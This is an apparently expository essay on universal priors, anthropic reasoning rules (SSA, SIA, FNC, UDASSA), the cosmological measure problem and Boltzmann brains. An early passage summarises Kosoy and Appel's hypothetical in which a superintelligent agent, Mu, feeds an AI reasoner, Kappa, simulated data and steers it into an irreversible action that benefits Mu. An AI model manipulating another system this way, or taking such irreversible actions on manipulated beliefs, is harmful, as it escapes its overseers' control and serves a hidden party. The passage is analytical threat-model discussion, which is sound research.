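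The reference machine determines which places are easy to describe. A machine that lists stars from newest to oldest would give the extra weight to an observer at the other end of the list. Finney hopes that one machine will someday turn out to be the obvious choice, but calls this relatively unlikely. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, argues for abandoning the universal distribution as an objective measure, both because there is no such machine and because computation covers only a small part of mathematics. Dai adds in *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA* that an AI built on the universal distribution might never accept that uncomputable phenomena exist, whatever evidence it saw.

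### Whether data repay the cost of the bridge

Kosoy and Appel argue that the length of the bridge rule slows learning, and they expect the rule to be longer than the laws. The estimate for the camera suggests that it could also be shorter, and neither side has written the programs. Hutter says that locating the observer adds only a tiny amount of length, but he counts mainly the address. Kosoy and Appel also have in mind the translation from something like a quantum wavefunction to pixel values, and from an agent's signals to its body's movements.

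An obvious reply is that even a long bridge rule adds at most a constant to a reasoner's total log loss. If the rule takes a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, a reasoner with the universal prior loses at most about 8,000 bits more than one that knew the rule from the start. A video camera produces that much data in a small fraction of a second.

Kosoy and Appel first answer that a short description doesn't guarantee fast learning for an agent that acts. In a game that rewards the agent only for entering the right password, each extra digit adds about 3.3 bits to the game's description but multiplies the expected number of attempts by ten. They are right, but a failed password reveals almost nothing, whereas nearly every camera frame carries information about the bridge rule. The comparison better fits the half of the bridge rule that concerns actions, because an agent may have to experiment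 to find out what its signals do.

Their other answer doesn't depend on the speed of learning. Data can make up for the length of a bridge rule only by eliminating shorter hypotheses that predict something else. Kosoy and Appel imagine an AI called Kappa that reasons this way, and a superintelligent agent called Mu in another, purely hypothetical universe. Mu simulates Kappa's surroundings and makes the simulated data very easy to locate. Suppose the laws take 16,000 bits in each universe, and Kappa's true bridge rule takes 8,000. If a program needs only 1,000 bits to find Mu's simulation and another 1,000 to pick out Kappa's data from everything else Mu simulates, the simulation hypothesis is 6,000 bits shorter. Kappa would then be almost certain it lives in the simulation. The two hypotheses predict the same data until Mu chooses to change the simulated data, perhaps to make Kappa take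 an irreversible action that benefits Mu.

Mu would face serious difficulties because it has no evidence about which parts of its universe a locator reads, or in what code. It could work out the shortest locators and place data where each would find them, but it would have to guess the reference machine, and for every locator there is another of about the same length that swaps 0 and 1. Covering more possibilities adds bits to the simulation hypothesis but doesn't rule it out. The threat also depends on the true bridge rule taking many bits to specify. If Kappa's bridge rule takes 3,000 bits instead of 8,000, the simulation's advantage falls from 6,000 bits to 1,000, which is still enormous but leaves much less room for errors in the estimates.

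Kosoy and Appel argue that universality is a weak defense of the universal prior. Universality guarantees that this prior stays above a fixed fraction of any computable prior, including one designed for an agent that understands its place in physics. But the fraction shrinks as the description of the better prior gets longer, and they say that description has to include the agent's own source code. They argue that a highly intelligent agent can't have short source code, so the fraction is tiny and the agent would need a great deal of data to make up for it.

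One proposal is to measure description length relative to the agent's source code, so that a hypothesis can refer to the code without adding to its length. This might also answer the objection that a standard reasoner initially considers itself about as likely to be a random clump of dust as a robot, since the bridge rules for the two are about equally long. The agent could instead look for the object that runs its code. But two agents with different code would then start with different priors over the same worlds.

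## Whether worlds with more observers should get more weight

Suppose world A takes 300 bits to describe and contains 10^10 observers who have made all the same scientific observations as the reasoner. World B takes 310 bits and contains 10^30 such observers. Description length alone favours A by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. If each world's weight is also multiplied by the number of observers the reasoner might be, B is favoured by about 10^17 to 1. Philosophers have long argued about whether to weight worlds this way, and a universal prior makes the question harder because it includes worlds with extremely large populations.

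### Three rules

Let P(W) be the prior of world W, and let N(W) be its number of matching observers, meaning those who share the reasoner's evidence. R(W) is the size of the reference class, which contains everyone the reasoner counts as someone they might have been. Each of the following is proportional to the posterior of W under one rule:

- self-sampling assumption (SSA): P(W) × N(W)/R(W)
- self-indication assumption (SIA): P(W) × N(W)
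- full non-indexical conditioning (FNC): P(W) × the probability that someone in W has all the reasoner's memories

SSA treats the reasoner as a random draw from the reference class. SIA first multiplies the prior by R(W), because a world with more people had more chances to contain the reasoner, and then makes the same draw. Neal (2006) points out in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that the draw divides by R(W), which cancels the multiplication, so SIA's result doesn't depend on who else is in the reference class.

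FNC is Neal's proposal. It uses the fact that somebody has the reasoner's memories, but ignores the fact that this person is the reasoner. In one of his examples, an experiment has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely. The reasoner is a subject, tosses a coin three times and gets heads, tails, tails. Knowing only that some subject got this result makes 20 subjects about 7 times as likely as one. But the reasoner also knows that this subject has a certain hair colour, schooling and opinion of rice pudding. Any one subject has only a tiny chance of fitting the whole description, so the chance that somebody fits it is almost exactly 20 times as high with 20 subjects as with one. SIA gives the same ratio.

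The agreement ends when a world is so large that somebody in it almost certainly has the reasoner's memories, because a probability can't rise above 1. The results for A and B therefore depend on the chance that a matching observer also shares the rest of the reasoner's memories:

| Rule | Factor for A | Factor for B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 10^10 | 10^30 | about 10^17 to 1 for B |
| SSA, if 1 in 100 of the reference class match in both worlds | 1/100 | 1/100 | 1,024 to 1 for A |
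| SSA, if 1 in 100 match in A and 1 in a million in B | 1/100 | 1/1,000,000 | about 10 million to 1 for A |
| FNC, if each matching observer has a 10^-40 chance | 10^-30 | 10^-10 | about 10^17 to 1 for B |
| FNC, if each matching observer has a 10^-5 chance | about 1 | about 1 | 1,024 to 1 for A |

Neal estimates that human brains could hold around 10^30,000,000,000 different sets of memories, even at one bit per neuron, so FNC agrees with SIA unless the universe is almost unimaginably large. If a hypothesis specifies every detail of a world, that world either contains someone with the reasoner's exact memories or doesn't. The reasoner can then assign a probability between 0 and 1 to that person's existence only if they can't work out what the program produces, which Neal allows.

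### Why the count cancels in UDASSA

In UDASSA, each observer pays for a locator. If all the matching observers in a world are equally easy to find, picking out one takes about 33 bits in A and 100 bits in B. One observer in A then has weight 2^-333, and one in B has weight 2^-410. Adding up all the matching observers gives

A: 10^10 × 2^-333 ≈ 2^-300  
B: 10^30 × 2^-410 ≈ 2^-310

and the odds return to 1,024 to 1 for A. The count cancels because a world's locators are prefix-free programs, whose weights sum to at most 1 however many observers they pick out. SIA in effect gives every observer a locator for free.

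The observer count doesn't cancel out if B is more crowded than A rather than larger. Suppose both worlds have 10^40 cells of space, and a locator is the address of a cell, which takes 133 bits in either world. The matching observers' locators have a total weight of 10^-30 in A and 10^-10 in B, so B is favoured by about 10^17 to 1, as under SIA. A program that identified matching observers and numbered them could skip the empty cells, which would mostly help A. If such a program took only 50 bits, which is implausibly few, the odds for B would fall to about 110 to 1.

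### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*. In 2100, physicists have two equally plausible theories left. The first implies a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion times as many. Before the physicists run an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher who accepts SIA says the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. If the experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of error and favours the first theory, the philosopher will still consider the second a million times more likely.

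Under a universal prior, a factor of a trillion corresponds to about 40 bits of description length, so the second theory could have laws 40 bits longer and still be as probable as the first. Under SIA, each doubling of the population offsets one more bit of description, though specifying the doubling often takes much less than a bit.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* defends the philosopher. It argues that the reasoner's existence is evidence like any other, and that a world with more people was more likely to contain the reasoner. It adds that nobody should be certain of SIA, so the experiment is still worth running. Rejecting SIA also leads to presumption. If archaeologists found strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people once lived, a philosopher who accepts SSA would tell them their data must be wrong, because being born as late as we were would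 be very unlikely with so many earlier people.

Neal defends applying SIA when two theories agree on the size of the universe but differ in how many observers it contains. His example is Marochnik's 1983 theory that Earth-like planets form only in a special region of the galaxy. If that region holds a tenth of the galaxy's stars, SIA lowers the odds of Marochnik's theory by a factor of ten relative to a theory that allows such planets everywhere.

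To test this, Neal imagines that about a dozen intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true. Those in our Sun discover that people live on Earth. If they don't know where in the galaxy the Sun is, this discovery is ten times less likely under Marochnik's theory, so they too favour the other theory by 10 to 1. Humans who apply SSA with a reference class of planet-dwellers stay at even odds, although both groups have the same information. Putting both groups in one reference class removes the disagreement, but the odds then depend on the number of star-dwellers, which seems irrelevant.

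Neal thinks no clear conclusion follows when the theories differ in the size of the universe. UDASSA with plain addresses also treats density and size differently, since it gives more weight to a world where observers are more crowded but not to one that is only larger. This makes the philosopher's verdict much easier to accept for a denser world than for a larger one.

*How to Select Observers* (Garisto, 2020) traces the dispute to how the observer was selected. A prison has one block with two cells and one with six, and a prisoner learns that their cell is number 2 in its block. If the prisoner was equally likely to be in any of the eight cells, the two cells numbered 2 are equally likely, and the probability of being in the small block is 1/2. If a warden instead picked a block at random and then a prisoner from it, the probability is 3/4. Weighting by the number of prisoners, as SIA does,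 is appropriate only in the first case. Garisto calls SIA a "kludge factor" because it always applies this weighting, even when the hypotheses are mutually exclusive.

On this analysis, whether a universal prior should count observers depends on what its weights mean. If they measure how much each world exists, an observer is drawn from all the worlds, so worlds with more observers should get more weight. If they are degrees of belief about which world is real, no one was drawn from across the worlds, so the number of observers should not add weight. Defenders of the self-indication assumption (SIA) would reject this second conclusion, because they treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers, even when only one of the hypotheses can be true.

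### What SSA costs

The standard objection to SSA is the Doomsday argument. Suppose humanity will total either 100 billion or 100 quadrillion people, with equal priors, and the reasoner is among the first 100 billion. The probability of being that early is 1 in the short history and one in a million in the long one, so SSA favours early extinction by a million to one. SIA gives the long history a million times more prior weight because it contains a million times more people, which cancels this factor and leaves the two histories equally likely.

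The argument can override known chances. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* describes a hypothetical device that will destroy the world only if a random number from 1 to 50 is 47. If survival would mean a thousand times as many people in total, SSA raises the probability of a 47 from 2 percent to about 95 percent before anyone has drawn the number.

SSA's answers also depend on the reference class. Bostrom's chapter *Observation Selection Theory* illustrates this with a machine that tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one observer with a black beard and one with a white beard, and on tails only one with a black beard. Each spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on. The observer-moment in which someone sees that their beard is black is one of four after heads and one of two after tails. If all of these belong to one reference class, the probability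 of heads after seeing a black beard is 1/3. Bostrom suggests that observer-moments with different information can belong to different classes. If those in which the observer knows that their beard is black form their own class, the probability is 1/2, and the Doomsday effect disappears.

Shrinking the reference class too far makes evidence useless. If it contains only matching observers, N(W)/R(W) is 1 in every world that has any, so the evidence doesn't favor any of those worlds over another. Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, shows that someone who reasons this way can't even learn whether the universe is hospitable to life, as long as a hostile universe would contain a few observers with the same experiences by chance.

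A wide reference class favours worlds with nobody else in them. *Noonday Argument* contends that penalising theories for their number of distinguishable observers leads to solipsism, the belief that one is the only being in the world. With a universal prior, we can compare this penalty with program length. If one observer in 10^10 matches the reasoner's evidence, SSA penalises the ordinary world by 33 bits, so a world containing only the reasoner gets more weight if leaving everyone else out adds fewer than 33 bits to the program. It probably adds many more, because the program must still produce the reasoner's detailed evidence of other people. But the penalty grows with the population, and it would exceed 3,300 bits for a reference class of 10^1000 observers.

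### Why SIA cannot be normalised

Gunter puts the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) into one formula. An observer-moment's probability is its world's prior times a measure μ, divided by E, the expected total measure of all observer-moments. SSA sets μ to 1/R(W) for observer-moments in the reference class, where R(W) is the number of them in world W, so each world's total measure is 1. SIA sets μ to 1 for every observer-moment, so E is the expected number of observer-moments. The formula gives probabilities only if E is finite.

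Under a universal prior, SIA's E is infinite. The forum comment *If we are using Solomonoff induction, won’t the expected population be infinite?* proves this with a single hypothesis, on which the population is 2^n with probability 2^-n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The expected population is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

A short program can compute these probabilities, so the universal prior gives the hypothesis positive weight. An infinite expectation multiplied by any positive weight is still infinite.

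Deterministic worlds with finite populations are enough to cause the same trouble. Take the 300-bit program for A and add a loop that runs it 2^1000 times, side by side. If the loop takes 60 bits, the new world has 2^-60 times A's weight and 2^1000 times its observers. Changing 1,000 to 2,000 takes perhaps one more bit and multiplies the observers by another 2^1000. (If exact copies shouldn't count separately, each run can differ in some detail that its inhabitants never see.)

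A steeper penalty for length doesn't help. Replace 2^-n with any positive weight g(n) that a computer can calculate, however fast it shrinks. Then, for each n:

1. Write a program that computes 1/g(n), rounds it up, and runs A that many times.
2. The program must contain A, the rule for g, and the number n. The first two take a fixed number of bits, and n takes little more than log2(n), so for large n everything fits into n bits. Instructions that do nothing can fill the remaining space.
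3. The program has weight g(n) and produces at least 1/g(n) observers, so it adds at least 1 to the sum.

Every large n adds at least 1, so the sum is infinite. This happens because the largest finite population an n-bit program can produce grows faster than any computable function of n.

SIA can still compare A with B, and the ratio is still about 10^17. But dividing by an infinite total gives A, B and every other world with a finite population probability zero. More data wouldn't help, because any world that fits the data can be run in a loop. SSA, FNC and UDASSA avoid the problem because they never multiply a world's prior by more than 1.

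### Dividing by running time

Penalising slow programs makes SIA's sum finite for worlds that halt. Under the variant of the speed prior with weight 2^-n / t, a program of n bits that runs for t steps can produce at most t observers, since computing each one takes at least one step. Its contribution is therefore at most

(2^-n / t) × t = 2^-n

and by Kraft's inequality the contributions of all halting programs sum to at most 1. Running A 2^1000 times takes about 2^1000 times as long, so the loop gains nothing. If A and B need the same number of steps per observer, the odds are again 1,024 to 1 for A. A world that produces more observers per step keeps its advantage.

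A world that never halts has no total running time. One can instead divide each observer's weight by the number of steps the program has taken when that observer appears. If an endless world produces one observer at every step, their total weight is

2^-n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

The sum in brackets grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. It reaches about 14 after a million steps and 28 after a trillion, and it has no limit, so a single endless program can make E infinite. Not every endless world does this, because the sum is only 2 if observers appear just at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

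Dividing by t² would make the first sum converge to about 1.64, but the observer at step 1 would then have 61 percent of the world's weight. Any such repair also needs a reason to think that computing time reduces weight in physical worlds, beyond the fact that the sum would otherwise diverge.

### The parallel with expected utility

Expected utility can fail to converge in the same way. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that chooses an input to an unknown function and cares about the output. The agent gives positive probability to every computable function that fits the finitely many inputs it has already tried. If its utility function is computable and unbounded, infinitely many terms in the expected utility of an untried input have absolute value at least 1, because the utility of some functions' outputs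 grows faster than the probability of those functions shrinks. The sum therefore converges only if the utility function is bounded.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly and value their perceptions. If a program can find, for any number, a finite string of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility, every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility. The theorem doesn't cover SIA directly, because the number of observers in a world isn't a function of one agent's perceptions, but the proofs have the same structure. The failure is worse for SIA because it leaves the beliefs themselves undefined, whereas an agent with divergent utilities still has coherent beliefs and only lacks a way to choose.

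The simplest remedy de Blanc considers is to bound the utility function, and another is to use a smaller set of hypotheses. Even when utilities are well defined, a best policy may not exist. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step.

### Caps, density and giving up SIA

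The counterpart of bounded utility is a cap on how many observers can count in a world's favour. With a cap of 10^100, SIA's sum is at most 10^100 and the posterior is well defined, but nearly all of the probability goes to worlds at or above the cap. A 50-bit loop that repeats A until it holds 10^100 observers multiplies A's weight by 2^-50 and its count by 10^90, so the looped world outweighs A by about 10^75 to 1. With a cap of 10^200, the reasoner would be just as confident of a population of at least 10^200. The forum comment asks what could justify a hard limit, and it's hard to think of a justification other than that SIA needs one. Excluding the large worlds from the prior has the same defect, and it also risks excluding the real world.

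Some defenders of SIA accept that it favours worlds with more observers. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* holds that SIA supports a universe with infinitely many people, and perhaps one in which every possible person exists. Gunter, who also prefers SIA, suggests counting the density of observers instead of their number. A world would then gain no extra weight from running A in a loop, though density is hard to define in some infinite worlds.

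The remaining option is to give up SIA. Of the alternatives, SSA needs a reference class, and FNC stops distinguishing between worlds once they are large enough to contain every possible observer. Neal mostly sets such worlds aside, which a universal prior can't do. Tomasik adds, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, that FNC itself favours worlds this large. UDASSA keeps the sum finite but gives identical observers unequal weights. Kosoy and Appel's framework depends only on whether a world runs the agent's program, so there is no observer count to multiply the world's weight by.

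Tomasik eventually dropped most anthropic reasoning. He now thinks of himself as the collection of all his copies and uses ordinary priors to compare worlds. The reasoner would then consider A 1,024 times as likely as B. But if all the copies choose alike and each can help one person, a choice affects 10^20 times as many people in B as in A. An agent that values everyone equally would therefore act much as if it had accepted SIA. Because its utility has no upper bound, the sum over all worlds diverges again.

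## Infinite worlds, the measure problem and Boltzmann brains

Observer counts can only be compared if they are finite. In a world with infinitely many observers, it isn't clear what fraction of them see any particular thing, so even a complete description of the world gives no likelihoods. Cosmologists face this problem because a leading theory of the early universe predicts infinitely many observers. They need a cosmological measure, a rule for assigning relative frequencies to events that each occur infinitely often. They call the search for one the measure problem.

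### Reordering an infinite population

Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, imagine an endless plain of black and white houses in a chessboard pattern, with one person locked in each. A single row is enough to show the difficulty. Along the row, the colours alternate:

B1 W1 B2 W2 B3 W3 …

Half the houses are black, so a resident might give a probability of 1/2 to being in a black one. But we can list the same houses in a different order, with two white houses after each black one:

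B1 W1 W2 B2 W3 W4 B3 W5 W6 …

Every house still appears exactly once, because neither colour runs out, but now only a third of the houses on the list are black. With nine white houses after each black one, the fraction would be a tenth. Reordering the list can give any fraction, as with the even numbers in Tegmark's example.

The second order has to jump around. By the time it reaches the 1,000th black house, it has already gone twice as far along the row for white ones, and the gap keeps growing. Dorr and Arntzenius therefore defend 1/2 on grounds of simplicity. In ordinary space, they would count the observers inside larger and larger spheres. They reject the principle that swapping observers should never change the probabilities. Under that principle, the chance of a black house would have to be 1/3, 1/10 and every other fraction at once, so anyone who accepted it would have to be certain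 that the number of observers is finite.

Simplicity doesn't always single out one way to count observers. Suppose a wall crosses an endless road, with houses every 100 metres to the west and every 10 kilometres to the east. Counting by distance from the wall puts 100 out of 101 residents in the west, but counting equal numbers of houses on each side puts half the residents in the west. Counting observers within spheres doesn't work in relativity, because the closest equivalent of a sphere in spacetime extends to infinity and can contain infinitely many observers.

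### Eternal inflation and its cut-offs

Inflation is a period of extremely fast expansion before the hot big bang. In many versions of the theory, parts of inflating space occasionally decay into pocket universes, which expand more slowly and may form stars. If the inflating volume triples in each step while a tenth of it decays, it still grows by a factor of 2.7 per step. Inflation therefore continues forever somewhere, even though it ends in each pocket. In *Making predictions in the multiverse*, Freivogel (2011) writes that string theory seems to allow a huge number of vacua, or states of empty space, each with its own physical constants. Eternal inflation would produce every one of them infinitely often.

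To predict whether we will measure A or B, we would like to compare the number of observers like us who find each result, but both numbers are infinite. *Lectures on Naturalness, String Landscape and Multiverse* (2020) traces the difficulty to the lack of a unique time that applies everywhere. Cosmologists can still define a cut-off by choosing a time variable, counting everything that happens before time t, and letting t grow without limit.

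The choice of time variable affects the answer even in the limit. Suppose the number of pockets doubles every year, and each pocket produces one civilisation at age 10 and another at age 20. By year t, the early civilisation has appeared in every pocket born by year t − 10, but the late one only in those born by year t − 20. Early civilisations therefore outnumber late ones by 2^10 (1,024) to 1, however large t is, even though every pocket eventually produces one of each.

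The most obvious time variable is proper time, the time measured by clocks that drift along with the expansion. The inflating regions grow so fast that young pockets vastly outnumber slightly older ones. Freivogel reports that under this cut-off an observer is exp(10^60) times as likely to live 13 billion years after the local big bang as 13.7 billion years after it. This is the youngness paradox, and it rules out the proper-time cut-off. Dorr and Arntzenius point out that almost all observers under this measure are "Boltzmann Babies", which form by chance in the heat shortly after a big bang and burn to death. Even given everything we have seen so far, the measure predicts that we are about to start burning too.

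De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse*, use the expansion of space as a clock. One unit of time passes when space stretches by a factor of e, about 2.7, whether that takes a tiny fraction of a second or billions of years. Inflating regions then all grow by about the same factor per unit of time, so young pockets have no enormous advantage. This clock is hard to define where space isn't expanding smoothly. It almost stops inside a galaxy, and drifting clocks can disagree where their paths cross. De Simone and colleagues describe several ways to fix this, which generally lead to different predictions. Freivogel knew of no observation against the scale-factor cut-off, but thought it seemed wrong for predictions to depend on the details of motion in our galaxy.

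The causal-patch cut-off follows a single path through spacetime and counts only events that can both send signals to it and receive signals from it. It is motivated by black holes, where physicists reached wrong conclusions by applying their usual approximations to regions that can't exchange signals. A patch contains finitely many events if its path has finite length. Some paths may last forever in a vacuum with zero energy, and the measure excludes them. Its predictions depend on where the path starts, so it needs a separate theory of initial conditions. With the scale-factor cut-off, the starting point normally stops mattering at late times.

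Freivogel shows that several measures agree if the path starts in the most stable vacuum with positive energy. That left him with two main candidates in 2011, the scale-factor cut-off and a global version of the causal patch. Both tend to predict a negative cosmological constant. Ours is positive, but he didn't consider the conflict certain. Both also raise the possibility that time ends. In a population that doubles every lifetime, about half of everyone ever born is alive at any moment, so the cut-off interrupts the same fraction of lives however late it comes. If the counts give real probabilities, each observer has some chance of running into the cut-off, even though nothing in the physics would cause time to stop.

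Physicists disagree about how serious the measure problem is. *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics and solves the inflationary entropy problem* (2011) holds that, strictly speaking, inflation makes no testable predictions until someone solves the measure problem. *Inflationary paradigm after Planck 2013* (2013) calls it an important open problem but denies that probability theory therefore fails. *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) still sets the problem aside and works with universes that are very large but finite.

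### The measure as part of the prior

Dorr and Arntzenius deny that having several measures is a reason to disbelieve in an infinite world. They treat the choice as part of the reasoner's prior. For a sufficiently specific world W, the probability of having some property F is a weighted average over simple measures:

P(I am F | W) = Σ w_i × μ_i(F)

Here μ_i(F) is the share of observers that measure i assigns to F, and simpler measures generally get larger weights w_i.

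Suppose one measure has a weight of 0.9 and gives our observations a probability of 10^-1000, while a second has a weight of 0.1 and gives them a probability of 0.01. The weighted average is about 0.001, so including the first measure lowers the world's likelihood only by a factor of ten. After the update, almost all the weight is on the second measure. The world's likelihood would be extremely low only if every simple measure made our observations extremely unlikely. Dorr and Arntzenius think this matches what cosmologists already do, since they usually respond to a failed cut-off by trying another one.

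Page (2014), in *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology*, instead makes the measure part of the theory, so a complete theory's likelihood is the normalised measure it gives to the observation. Dorr and Arntzenius find this puzzling if it means that, besides all the facts about fields and spacetime, there is a fact about which measure is the true one. No such fact is needed if the measure belongs to the prior, but a prior over worlds then has to include a prior over ways of finding oneself in them, much as it did with locators. Dorr and Arntzenius acknowledge that simplicity alone can't supply this second prior, because some very simple measures count rocks as observers.

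### Observers from empty space

If a constant vacuum energy causes our universe's accelerating expansion, space will become almost empty and approach a state called de Sitter space. Quantum theory gives de Sitter space a temperature, which for our universe is about 2.3 × 10^-30 degrees above absolute zero. Anything at a positive temperature fluctuates, and a large enough fluctuation could produce a working brain, complete with false memories of an orderly past. This is a Boltzmann brain. The rate at which objects of mass M appear is roughly

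exp(−M/T)

where T is the temperature, in matching units. De Simone and colleagues estimate this rate for several kinds of observer, in vacua that are hotter than ours and so more favourable:

- a solar system in which observers evolve: exp(−10^85)
- a one-kilogram human brain: exp(−10^51)
- any device that stores the 10^16 bits they attribute to a brain: at most exp(−10^16)

The last figure is an upper limit, and they doubt any real device could reach it. In our colder vacuum, the same formula gives about exp(−3 × 10^69) for a one-kilogram brain.

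Boltzmann brains form at a nonzero rate, however small, so a given region of expanding space produces an unlimited number of them if the vacuum lasts forever. It produces only finitely many ordinary observers, because stars burn out. Infinitely many of the Boltzmann brains share any particular person's memories, and most are isolated brains, because each extra kilogram makes a fluctuation much rarer. Observers formed by fluctuation can also outnumber ordinary ones when the vacuum's lifetime is finite. Freivogel considers a vacuum that lasts about as long as its recurrence time, after which it should return close to an earlier state. One causal patch would then contain about 10^22 ordinary Earths and about exp(10^123) Earths that formed by fluctuation.

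The vacuum might decay first. Page concluded in 2008 that the least unattractive solution was for ours to decay within about 20 billion years. The scale-factor cut-off allows it to last much longer, because new pockets keep producing ordinary observers at the same exponential rate at which old space produces Boltzmann brains. The ratio of brains to ordinary observers is then finite, and for most vacua it is roughly

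rate of producing brains / rate of vacuum decay

A vacuum therefore has to decay faster than it produces brains, though ours could still last around exp(3 × 10^69) years. But De Simone and colleagues need this to hold for every vacuum that can support brains, out of perhaps 10^500 vacua, because a single exception could produce enough brains to outnumber all ordinary observers. The vacuum that fills most of the multiverse must meet a stricter condition, and probably has to produce no brains at all.

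The fluctuations may also not really produce brains. Dorr and Arntzenius note that Boddy, Carroll and Pollack have raised this possibility for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and that others have done so for pilot-wave theory. A vacuum state can be completely static even though a measuring device placed in it would record fluctuations, so whether brains really form in it depends on what the quantum state represents.

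### Theories that undermine their own evidence

Suppose astronomical evidence convinces someone of a theory in which Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. According to the theory, almost everyone who remembers that evidence is a Boltzmann brain whose memories arose by chance. Anyone who accepts the theory therefore loses their reason for believing it. Sean Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable and writes that they "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed".

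Azhar and colleagues agree, and show why ordinary updating doesn't solve the problem. Suppose everyone in your mental state is an ordinary observer under theory 1, which has prior probability 0.01, but only one in 10^100 is under theory 2, which has prior probability 0.99. The chance that theory 2 is true and you are an ordinary observer is about 10^-100. So you can do science if theory 1 is true, but almost certainly can't if theory 2 is. Azhar and colleagues reject theory 2 as useless for science, without claiming to have shown that it is false.

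A theory's uselessness is a good reason not to work on it, but it doesn't determine the theory's weight in a prior. Carroll suggests giving such theories a prior of zero or close to it. Azhar and colleagues object that this makes the theories sound hard to believe. Uselessness also seems a strange reason to give a low weight to a simple set of physical laws, especially as those laws may describe ordinary observers as well as rival laws do.

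Remembering that our surroundings haven't dissolved in the last few seconds doesn't by itself show that we aren't Boltzmann brains, because at each moment some Boltzmann brains have the same memory. If we could trust that memory, the stability of our surroundings would count strongly against the theory.

### Whether we may assume we are typical

The argument that we are probably Boltzmann brains assumes that we are equally likely to be any observer with our experiences. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki argue that this assumption is unjustified. Their best-known example compares a theory in which intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere greatly outnumber humans with one in which there are no such beings. It would be absurd to reject the first theory just because it makes humans atypical.

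Azhar and colleagues reply that they assume typicality only among observers in the same mental state, and humans can tell that they don't live on Jupiter. They change the story so that "jovians" are people on Earth with an undetectable gene. Theory A says that 100 billion people have the gene and 100 million don't. Theory B says that there are only 100 million people and nobody has it. You catch a disease and take a drug that cures carriers of the gene but makes everyone else sicker. If you get sicker, that result had a probability of 1/1,001 under theory A and 1 under theory B, so it counts strongly against theory A.

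Dorr and Arntzenius apply typicality more widely. They consider a theory on which human-like creatures whose DNA has three or more base pairs are 10,000 times as likely to evolve as creatures like us, whose DNA has two. Discovering that ours has two would surely count against the theory. They doubt that it matters much if the other creatures look like lizards instead, unless the lizards' minds are so alien that it's unclear whether they count as observers.

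To deal with Boltzmann brains, Hartle and Srednicki would combine the physical theory with a separate probability distribution over which observer we are, and give a positive probability only to places near a big bang. Azhar and colleagues object that the freedom to choose this distribution would let a theory predict almost anything. In a large enough universe, somebody wrongly measures the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 5 kelvin instead of 2.7, so one could choose a distribution that places us there. This objection is strong if all distributions are equally acceptable, but weaker if complicated ones get less weight, since "near a big bang" is much easier to specify than a list of places where a measurement goes wrong.

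*Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020) traces the problem to a temporal version of the disputed assumption, a prior that treats every time in the universe's history as about equally likely to be now. In an endless history, the period with stars is a negligible part. A bias towards that period avoids the problem, but *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) argues that bias creates other puzzles, including about when to defer to objective chances. Garisto also finds that treating some observers as more typical than others can help with Boltzmann brains.

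### Boltzmann brains under UDASSA

UDASSA, which weights observer-moments by the programs that output them, provides such a bias. It needs no cut-off because a world's locators have a total weight of at most 1, even if the world contains infinitely many observers.

Suppose first that a locator is an address in space and time. Locating a camera pixel on Earth took about 410 bits. The smallest region of our vacuum likely to contain a one-kilogram Boltzmann brain is so large that an address within it takes about 4 × 10^69 bits. Infinitely many brains don't make up for this, because only about one in 2^(4 × 10^69) addresses of any given length leads to a brain. All the brains together therefore get at most about that fraction of the addresses' weight. Some very late times have short descriptions, such as "10^(10^70) years after the big bang", but there are at most 2^n descriptions of n bits,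 and a place with a short description is no more likely than any other to contain a brain.

A locator could instead search the world's history. If it searches for your exact experience, it has to contain a description of that experience, and a program that printed the experience directly would be shorter because it could leave out the world and the search. Or the locator could contain a general test for brains and select the nth one that passes. But the contents of these brains are random, so an experience of 8 million bits occurs roughly once in 2^8,000,000 brains, and specifying n takes about 8 million bits, which is no shorter than printing the experience.

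An ordinary world and its locator took only 30,000 bits in the earlier example, so the ordinary observer has far more weight than a Boltzmann brain found by either search. A reasoner with orderly experiences should therefore conclude that they are an ordinary observer, even if their world contains far more Boltzmann brains than ordinary observers.

This answer gives no reason to reject theories with many Boltzmann brains. Ordinary observers have the same addresses whether the vacuum decays or lasts forever, so their experiences are about equally likely under both theories. By contrast, someone who assumes typicality would reject the stable vacuum. The answer also doesn't show that orderly experiences were likely. If a general test for brains is short, the locators that use it could give a large total weight to Boltzmann brains with confused experiences, even though those brains contribute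 very little to the weight of an orderly experience.

The calculation assumes that addresses can start from a known point, such as our big bang. In eternal inflation, a locator must first find the right pocket universe, and if that took more than about 8 million bits, a program that printed the experience directly would be shorter. The calculation also assumes that no late brain with your memories is in an easily described place. There are at most 2^30,000 locators of 30,000 bits, so the chance that one of them points to such a brain is about 2^-7,970,000.

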